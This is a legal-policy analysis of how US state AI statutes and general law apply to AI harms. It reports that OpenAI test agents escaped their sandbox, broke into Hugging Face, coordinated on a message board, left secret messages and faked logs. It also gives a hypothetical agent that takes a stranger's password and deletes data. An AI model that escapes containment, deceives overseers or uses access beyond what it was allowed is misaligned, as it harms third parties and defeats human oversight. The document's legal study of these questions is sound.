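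The retailer is the obvious candidate because it set the task and will use the list. It could object that it neither chose the third agent nor knew it existed. The second agent's supplier could say its software only answered a request. Colorado's officials faced a similar question about staffing agencies, but a staffing agency at least knows it is ranking people.

These chains also make it harder to give accurate notices. From October 2027, a Connecticut employer must tell applicants the trade name of covered technology before making a decision. A retailer whose agent chooses its own tools may not know the name in time. It could comply by limiting the agent to a list of approved tools, which would also make the agent easier to supervise.

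### Harm during an intended use

A developer's duties in Colorado depend on the uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. This works reasonably well for a scoring tool. If a landlord uses an office assistant to rank tenants, the forbidden use itself causes the harm.

An agent can cause harm during a use that its developer intended. Suppose a company sells an agent for maintaining software, and a customer uses it for that. The agent's password has expired, so it takes another company's password from a shared file and deletes that company's data. The developer would want the court to treat the break-in as the use, since it did not intend that, while the victim would want the court to treat software maintenance as the use. Wording that refers only to "intended uses" does not settle which is right.

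Under a foreseeability test, the court would ask whether the developer should have expected an agent to behave this way when something blocked its task. A developer that had seen similar behavior in testing would have a weak defense, even if its contract prohibited unauthorized access.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack the company.

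| Law | What it requires | How the break-in fits |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act | a decision or action about a consumer in a listed area | no such decision or action |
| California's privacy regulations | a decision that provides or denies a listed good | no such decision |
| Connecticut's and Illinois's employment rules | an employment decision | no such decision |
| Texas's prohibitions | intent to cause one of the listed harms | no sign of that intent |
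| SB 53, catastrophic risk | listed conduct, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | the conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| SB 53, loss of control | death or bodily injury | nobody was hurt |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk | disputed |

The decision-based laws would not apply even if the agents had copied personal data, because copying a user's records is not a decision about that user's job or loan. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported soon after the break-in that it was unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data. California's data-breach law requires disclosure, but it puts that duty on the company that suffers the breach.

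According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. If an employee had recruited colleagues this way, a prosecutor might call it encouraging a crime. Texas bans AI that encourages crime, but the ban concerns encouraging "a person", and these messages were for other agents. The attorney general would also have to prove that OpenAI built or used the agents to encourage crime, when its purpose was to measure how well they could hack.

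### Whether OpenAI had to report it

The last provision that might cover the break-in is the one in California's SB 53 on models that deceive their developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the break-in against each part of that provision. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way California does, so the analysis matters for all three states.

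First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have done this, but might simply have used every available means to solve their task. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that, according to Mission Local, found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is much better evidence of deception than leaving a test environment.

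The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking within a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena point out that nobody appears to have designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. KQED's description of the law as expressly excluding this kind of evaluation is too broad.

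The last part, evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena argue that a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The attorney general could reply that hundreds of agents had just done two things on SB 53's list, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading their developer's control. But SB 53 does not specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the models were always this dangerous, the break-in revealed the risk without increasing it. The word "demonstrates" helps the attorney general somewhat, because an event can demonstrate an increase that happened earlier, during training.

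California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings on the faked logs. Those findings strengthen the case for a mandatory report, though it is still uncertain.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible, but the bill's rule on autonomous behavior also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

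The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI's public account on July 21 contained more than that.

### What California has pleaded

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, cites two laws in its caption. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act to end a public nuisance. Neither law defines AI, and both can apply to a company in any industry. The complaint's introduction describes AI models as "complex software that can power autonomous AI 'agents'", without citing a definition from any AI statute.

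Attorney General Bonta avoids most of the obstacles in the AI statutes by relying on these general laws. He does not have to identify a consequential decision, measure the computation used in training or show a billion dollars in damage, but he does have to prove more about OpenAI's conduct.

Part of the California Attorney General's case is about deception. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If the Attorney General proves that the assurances were misleading, it does not matter whether OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone.

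Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published safety plan, the same evidence could show that OpenAI violated SB 53, which would make the conduct an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

A public nuisance claim normally requires a danger that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and Hugging Face is one company. The complaint therefore describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, on websites, code databases and a foreign government's health records, and alleges that any product connected to the internet could be at risk. California courts have allowed this kind of claim against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes, so it can cover more than smoke and noise. OpenAI could still argue that a series of separate intrusions is not one continuing danger to the public.

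In Boone's report, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. According to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring models' reasoning. These changes bear on whether OpenAI still endangers the public, and so on what a judge should order, but they do not rebut the allegation that its earlier assurances were false.

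Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, alleging that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state can subpoena information about incidents too small to fall under SB 53, but only after officials know enough to start an investigation.

Several nonprofits have used the same law to sue the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. A false police report can seriously harm a person, but it does not deny anyone a job or a loan, so the decision-based laws would not cover it. Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits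 are private plaintiffs, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves.

### The defense that AB 316 removes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

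The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. This definition covers both simple scoring tools and agents, although the statute does not mention agents. The statute has no list of covered decisions, no computation threshold and no minimum loss. A company whose agent deletes a stranger's files cannot defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to do it.

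The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as Assembly Member Krell introduced it in January 2025, covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI. Legislators later added the word "modified," which brings in a company that adapts another company's model. They also added text that preserves other defenses, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

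The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a duty, so the victim must still prove a claim under some other law. A defendant may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts will have to tell these similar arguments apart, often by looking at the defendant's own test records. For example, a developer that has already seen its agents leave a closed environment will struggle to argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

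An agent's developer and its user can both be at fault for the same harm. Suppose an agent causes $200,000 in damage after the user gave it unnecessary access to outside systems and the developer ignored warnings that it exceeded its instructions. Each defendant can argue that the other was careless, but neither can assign a share of the blame to the agent. California generally lets a victim collect all of its financial losses from any defendant at fault, so if one defendant went bankrupt, the victim could still recover the full $200,000 from the other.

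AB 316 might not apply to Bonta's lawsuit, because the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The plaintiff is the People of California, but the attack was on Hugging Face. Bonta could answer that a public nuisance harms the People. In the complaint's introduction, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which anticipates a defense that AB 316 still allows, that the harm was not foreseeable.

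### Older law on electronic agents

State law has defined *electronic agents* for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term for a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. The drafters had ordinary automated ordering in mind, but in their official comments they anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

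This law helps with the case of the client whose assistant canceled the home insurance. The client chose the assistant and asked it to cut bills, so a court would probably treat the cancellation as the client's own act. The model law lets a person undo certain mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but it has no similar rule for mistakes by the person's own agent.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not help a company when an AI agent damages its computers. The Act applies to transactions between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and Hugging Face had no such agreement with the agents that broke in. The Act's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough to cover them, but its rules for such agents concern contracts and records.

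The duties in the main state AI acts do not depend on whether a system is an agent. A new definition of "agent" would have to avoid a problem with the one in the nonprofits' complaint, which is borrowed from OpenAI's own guide and describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". If a statute used that wording, a company could argue that an agent that exceeded its instructions was no longer acting on the company's behalf. A definition based on what the system can do, such as run software or make purchases without approval for each step, would still cover that agent. Connecticut's working group will have to choose a definition if it recommends liability rules for small businesses' agents by February 2027.

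### The argument that existing law is enough

Opponents of new rules can point out that negligence law already covers a company whose agent causes damage. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 316 cites the long-standing rule that everyone is responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A business that gives an agent broad internet access and leaves it unsupervised may be careless in the same way as one that leaves heavy machinery running. Negligence law is the best legal option for the company in the third test harm because it covers agents of any size and has no billion-dollar minimum.

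The reply is weaker for harms like the one at Hugging Face. A negligence case needs a victim whose losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. OpenAI also said it was working with Hugging Face on a fuller report. Courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a victim that lost business but no data might recover nothing. A negligence rule also does not require a company to tell the state about an escape that injured nobody, though such an escape may be the best warning of a worse one.

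The plaintiff also has to show what ordinary care requires. Johnson reports that METR told Congress many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models through written instructions. OpenAI could cite that practice as evidence that it met the industry's standard. Courts consider such evidence, but they can still find that a whole industry has been careless.

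Computer-crime law might also apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, it would likely have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act covers this type of damage, but a foreign state would have meant to break in. The federal offenses for unauthorized access generally require someone to have acted intentionally, and OpenAI gave no instruction to enter Hugging Face's systems. Prosecutors would therefore struggle to prove intent, as the Texas attorney general would with a hiring tool that nobody meant to be biased. They would have a much stronger case against a person who sent an agent to attack a competitor.

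### Proposals for earlier reports

Arnold and Llerena, who write for the Institute for Law & AI, would leave liability to other laws and change what companies must report. They want companies to report loss of control and model theft even if nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of other events that could change the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. Proof of deception could still trigger a report, but it would no longer be required. As they point out, officials often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer until they have the information the report is supposed to provide.

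A trigger this broad could produce many reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every security incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that a short report is a small burden, so it can have a wider trigger than more demanding duties. For less urgent events, they suggest periodic and anonymized reports. They would also let agencies update the triggers and demand further details. Those details matter because the first summary of an incident may leave out the most important facts.

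OpenAI has proposed narrower wording. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". The word "could" would let the rule apply before an attack succeeds. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify.

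OpenAI's proposal is a poor fit for the third test harm because an incident must both bypass security controls and compromise confidential information. If an agent gets past another company's security and deletes its files without reading or copying them, it has arguably not compromised confidential information. An agent that uses access it already has to shut down a supplier's system may not have bypassed any controls either. Arnold and Llerena's broader test would cover either incident if it revealed a failed safeguard. But as long as the reporting duty falls only on frontier developers, neither proposal would require a report from a company whose agent runs on a smaller model.

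## What the wordings have in common and where they differ

The table applies each law's wording to the five test harms and gives the word or phrase that decides each result. "Covered" means only that the law imposes some relevant duty, which may be no more than a notice.

| Law and start of duties | Hiring tool ranks older applicants lower | Assistant ranks tenants | Agent damages another company's computers | Frontier model helps with a biological weapon | Companion chatbot encourages self-harm |
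|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 act (January 2027) | Covered: *ranking* | Arguable: *by a person* | Not covered: *about a consumer* | Not covered: *about a consumer* | Not covered: *about a consumer* |
| Texas HB 149 (in force) | Not covered: *intent* | Not covered: *intent* | Not covered: *a person* | Not covered: *incite or encourage* | Arguable: *intentionally aims* |
| California privacy regulations (January 2027) | Arguable: *human involvement* | Arguable: *human involvement* | Not covered: *significant decision* | Not covered: *significant decision* | Not covered: *significant decision* |
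| California employment regulations (in force) | Covered: *facilitates* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* |
| California SB 947 (July 2027) | Arguable: *to violate* | Not covered: *employee* | Not covered: *employee* | Not covered: *employee* | Not covered: *employee* |
| Illinois HB 3773 (in force) | Covered: *effect* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* |
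| Connecticut hiring notices (October 2027) | Arguable: *meaningfully alters* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* | Not covered: *employment* |
| Frontier laws in California (in force), New York and Illinois (January 2027) | Not covered: *catastrophic risk* | Not covered: *catastrophic risk* | Not covered: *$1 billion* | Covered: *expert-level* | Not covered: *more than 50* |
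| Chatbot laws in California (in force), Colorado and Connecticut (January 2027) | Not covered: *conversation* | Not covered: *self-harm* | Not covered: *conversation* | Not covered: *self-harm* | Covered: *self-harm* |

No law in the table covers the agent that damages another company's computers. None clearly covers the tenant ranking either, and the two arguable cases depend on how the landlord used the assistant, not on what happened to the tenants. More laws cover the hiring tool, but their consequences are very different. An employer in Illinois or California may be liable for the tool's discriminatory effect, while Colorado's 2026 act mainly requires notices and reviews.

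### Three patterns and their exceptions

Legislators in Colorado and Connecticut started with a duty of reasonable care and ended with notice requirements. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found a similar shift across the country. Eight of the laws and regulations it reviewed required companies to tell people about AI, while few required impact assessments or risk-management policies. The paper compares this with the "notice and choice" model in privacy law, which dates to 1973. Critics of that model say it leaves consumers to protect themselves, though consumer and labor advocates argue that people can't use their existing rights if they don't know AI was involved.

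The pattern holds mainly for general laws on decisions. Texas replaced its proposed duty of care with prohibitions that require intent. The employment rules in Illinois and California are in one way stricter than a duty of care, because an employer that took reasonable care can still be liable for a discriminatory effect. Chatbot laws require safeguards as well as disclosures. Montana's SB 212, enacted in 2025, requires a risk-management policy for critical infrastructure facilities, although a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

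The Colorado, Connecticut and Texas texts also no longer use the term "high-risk", but the replacement wording is not always narrower. Colorado's 2026 act covers fixed formulas that the 2024 act probably missed. It is narrower about the role of an output, which, as ZwillGen points out, must now affect the outcome rather than just be capable of affecting it.

Other states still use the older vocabulary. Utah's SB 226 (2025) applies to "high-risk" interactions, in which someone could reasonably rely on generative AI for a significant financial, legal or medical decision. Gluck and colleagues also find Colorado's structure in laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. Rules on automated decisions are also still spreading through privacy statutes, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists new ones in Alabama and Oklahoma.

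Definitions of AI itself vary much less than definitions of chatbots, which vary the most. According to Gluck and colleagues, most states adapt the AI definition written by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and Texas copied it word for word. Maine's chatbot definition covers any software that "simulates human conversation and interaction", while New York's definition of an AI companion also refers to features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions. A shop's customer-service bot could easily meet Maine's definition but not New York's.

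The third pattern is the move from one general statute to several specific ones. NYU CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) found that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" algorithmic discrimination bills introduced in 2025 failed, and it attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programs. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (2026) found that general bills were even rarer in 2026, when legislators in 30 states were considering more than 60 bills centered on chatbots.

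Newer laws also tend to impose fewer kinds of duty. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) sorts duties into twelve kinds, such as assessments, labeling and appeals. It lists eight for Colorado's 2024 act and three each for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

This pattern also has exceptions. Colorado's 2026 act still covers seven areas of life, and Texas's prohibitions apply in any area. Connecticut's legislators put separate topics into a single law with 39 sections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. A Vermont bill, H.341, would combine rules on foundation models with rules on automated decisions.

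Specific bills may be easier to pass. Gluck and colleagues report that legislatures enacted 24% of the 2025 bills aimed at a particular technology and 15% of those aimed at a use or context. But their count of enacted bills includes bills that had passed both chambers and were still waiting for a governor. One of the nine use-based bills they counted as enacted was California's SB 7, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. Without it, the 15% figure falls to about 13%.

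### What researchers have counted

Estimates of how many AI bills states considered in 2025 depend on what counts as an AI bill. Gluck and colleagues' count of 210 leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of 589 private-sector bills. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* puts the total at over 1,000, and its largest theme is government's own use of AI.

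Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills for keywords and identified 3,124 AI bills. They used a language model to classify each bill, and people checked its work. They classified 61.7% as regulatory, but a quarter only set up task forces, studies or reports. The number of AI bills in a state is therefore weak evidence of how much it regulates.

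*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) examined wording more directly. It used software to group 1,804 state and federal bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, by the words they share. The largest group, with 542 bills, concerned synthetic content such as deepfakes. A group on consumer protection, which includes duties for high-risk systems, had 319 bills.

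The researchers then compared the bills with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, the company in the pending hiring lawsuit. The others came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and from ALEC, a group that writes model legislation for states. A bill counted as highly similar if it closely matched at least ten of a model's sentences. Twelve bills were highly similar to the Lawyers' Committee's text, nine to Workday's and four to ALEC's. The number similar to Workday's fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025, after press coverage and opposition from advocates.

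These numbers are small, but Pham and colleagues looked only for copying from those three models, so they would not have found text that one state's legislators copied from another's. Their method also barely registers the edits that matter most in a definition. It would score two sentences as nearly identical if they differed only in using "unlawful" or "unjustified", although that difference could decide a case.

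Their other method avoids that problem by mapping how the definitions within one bill depend on each other. Each defined term is a point on the map, with an arrow to every other defined term its definition uses. If the arrows form a loop, the definitions are circular. Pham and colleagues found a loop of three terms in a federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024. They note that some loops need only a minor clarification, but others may create loopholes.

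Colorado's 2026 act also contains a circular definition. In the text published by the Colorado General Assembly, "consequential decision" excludes routine student-support processes that do not "materially influence a consequential decision", and the definition of "materially influence" refers back to a consequential decision. Suppose a university uses software to choose students for a tutoring program. If the software's output also affects who keeps a scholarship, the circularity causes no problem, because the scholarship decision can be examined separately. If only the tutoring place is at stake, the definitions just refer to each other, and a court would have to decide whether choosing students for tutoring is a consequential decision.

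None of these studies measures how many bills use each test of an output's influence, such as "capable of altering" or "principal basis". Their counts therefore cannot show whether states in general have raised that threshold, as Connecticut did.

### Harms between the two vocabularies

Most of the laws in the table are worded to cover either decisions about people or catastrophes. Neither kind covers a harm that involves no decision about a listed good and is too small for the frontier laws. Such harms include the damaged computers, a chatbot that gives one patient the wrong drug dose, a cloned voice that tricks someone into sending money, and software that adds $20 to a tenant's rent.

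Legislators have filled parts of this gap one product at a time, with chatbot laws and deepfake bills, and they are starting to do the same for personalized pricing. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses such pricing to show that one practice can cause several kinds of harm, since it can invade privacy through the data it relies on and also cost the buyer money. A 2025 New York law requires sellers to disclose personalized pricing, whether or not the higher price kept anyone from getting the product. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, the National Retail Federation is challenging that law on free-speech grounds.

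This approach works best when a product has a recognizable form and the public has seen the harm. It has produced little law on agents so far. Gluck and colleagues found that few 2025 bills addressed agents directly, and their examples are mostly of governments trying the technology out. Delaware set up a program for testing agents under supervision, and Virginia's governor started using an agent to find regulations to cut. Gluck and colleagues also warn that the usual risk assessments may not work well for agents, because an agent passes through many decision points and the source of a harm is hard to trace.

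Bills in Maryland and Michigan instead borrow from product liability. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that these bills would make developers, and sometimes deployers, liable for harm caused by a defective design or a failure to warn. This liability would not require a listed decision or a billion dollars in damage. The drawback is that it usually applies only after someone has been hurt.

### Uses, models or companies

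Supporters of use-based rules argue that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* says that a small model in a sensitive setting can do at least as much harm as a large one. The third test harm supports this, because the agent could run on a model of any size. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial interest in AI startups, adds in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that small companies can't afford dozens of lawyers. Rules on development would therefore help the largest companies and leave consumers with fewer products.

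A model-based threshold can address the concern about startups. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the models trained with the most computation cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. It also argues that training computation is fairly easy to measure and, for a given type of model, closely related to what the model can do. A regulator can apply such a threshold before anyone has used the model, which matters when the risk is that the model could help someone make a weapon.

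Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier rules should instead apply to the companies that build the most powerful systems. Their main evidence against model thresholds is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Models like it perform better when they have more computing power to work through a question, and a count of training computation leaves that out. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, and the combined system may be as dangerous as one large model.

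They add that training computation is hard to measure, partly because it is unclear whether a developer should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data or to run a training method that failed. SB 53 specifies that later training counts, but leaves other questions open. If states answer them differently, the same model could be covered in California and exempt in New York under nearly identical wording.

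The Center for Data Innovation proposes an alternative, which is to define frontier models by their abilities. It wants Congress to have a federal center develop a definition that changes as the technology does. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. Their objection is strongest if the duties depend on what a developer's own tests find, and would matter less if someone else did the testing.

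Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against use-based rules on the grounds that the most worrying properties of frontier systems, such as a tendency to deceive, arise during training. They add that customers can't detect these properties and may even be the victims. This is their best argument, because a rule about how customers use a system does little about a system that blackmails its customers.

The paper's argument that use-based rules are also too broad is less convincing. Its example is a small business that advertises a job on social media and might have had to write an impact assessment under Texas's first bill, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. But by the paper's own description, that bill exempted small businesses. The bill also applied only if the system's output outweighed every other factor in the decision. Colorado's 2026 act excludes advertising altogether. The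 paper is more convincing when it argues that a broad definition of "decision" can cover many small steps before the final one, which is also a problem with agents.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion in a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. That would include a well-funded startup with little revenue, to which SB 53's fullest duties don't apply. It would not include a small company that adapts someone else's model into a dangerous agent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such cases may need other rules, since they propose a company trigger only for frontier risks.

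Other writers want similar changes. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht argues that policy should target AI companies and who controls data, computing power and models, rather than what the models produce. An essay in Fortune (2026) calls for continuous safety management because nobody can test a model in advance with tools that don't exist yet. Lawfare reports that the federal executive branch is considering an industry body whose rules would bind all frontier developers.

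Changing the trigger would not close every gap, because the trigger determines only who has duties. SB 53 already applied to OpenAI, for example, but state officials concluded that the law's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether general law fills the gap

Some gaps in AI statutes may be deliberate. If consumer-protection, lending and negligence law already apply to a harm, a separate AI duty adds compliance costs and perhaps conflicting standards. The law firm Manatt takes this view of a 2024 Texas case in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, concluding that states do not need new legislation to regulate the use of AI.

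The case concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarized patients' conditions for staff in at least four Texas hospitals. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General's Office said in a September 2024 press release that the figure was likely inaccurate. The office relied on the state's deceptive trade practices law. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. It paid nothing. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures.

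General law probably worked better here than the AI statutes would have. Colorado's 2026 act excludes tools that only summarize information for human review, and Texas's AI act, passed later, would have required proof of a harmful purpose. But Paxton's case depended on what Pieces had told the hospitals. A company that sold the same kind of software without making claims about its accuracy would have been much harder to pursue for deception, even if its summaries were worse.

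The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, in July 2025. Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, so it could penalize a reliable borrower for other students' defaults. The office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleges that the model was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants this way than white applicants. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

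Earnest agreed to drop both practices, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly to the state. These duties resemble the risk-management program in Colorado's 2024 act, which legislators have since repealed. Campbell obtained them under ordinary consumer-protection and fair-lending law, without having to prove intent. California's privacy regulations would have been less useful, because they exempt most of the data in consumer loan applications.

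The two settlements are good evidence that general law can cover AI, but no court ruled on the attorneys general's theories, so the law's limits remain untested. The settlements' duties bind only Pieces and Earnest, and another lender that has never tested its model has no similar duty until an attorney general investigates it. An AI statute can require notices or records from every company it covers, which makes such a lender easier to find.

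Both cases also involved a company and its customers. Chatbot cases fit that pattern, and Gluck and colleagues note that Utah and Florida have sued Snapchat over its chatbot's treatment of minors. The agent that damages a stranger's computers fits less well, because its operator may never have sold or told the victim anything. California's suit against OpenAI will test how far general law extends to such cases.

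Not every gap is deliberate. Colorado's legislators clearly chose to leave discrimination to civil-rights law in 2026, but Senator Wiener considers SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in a mistake.
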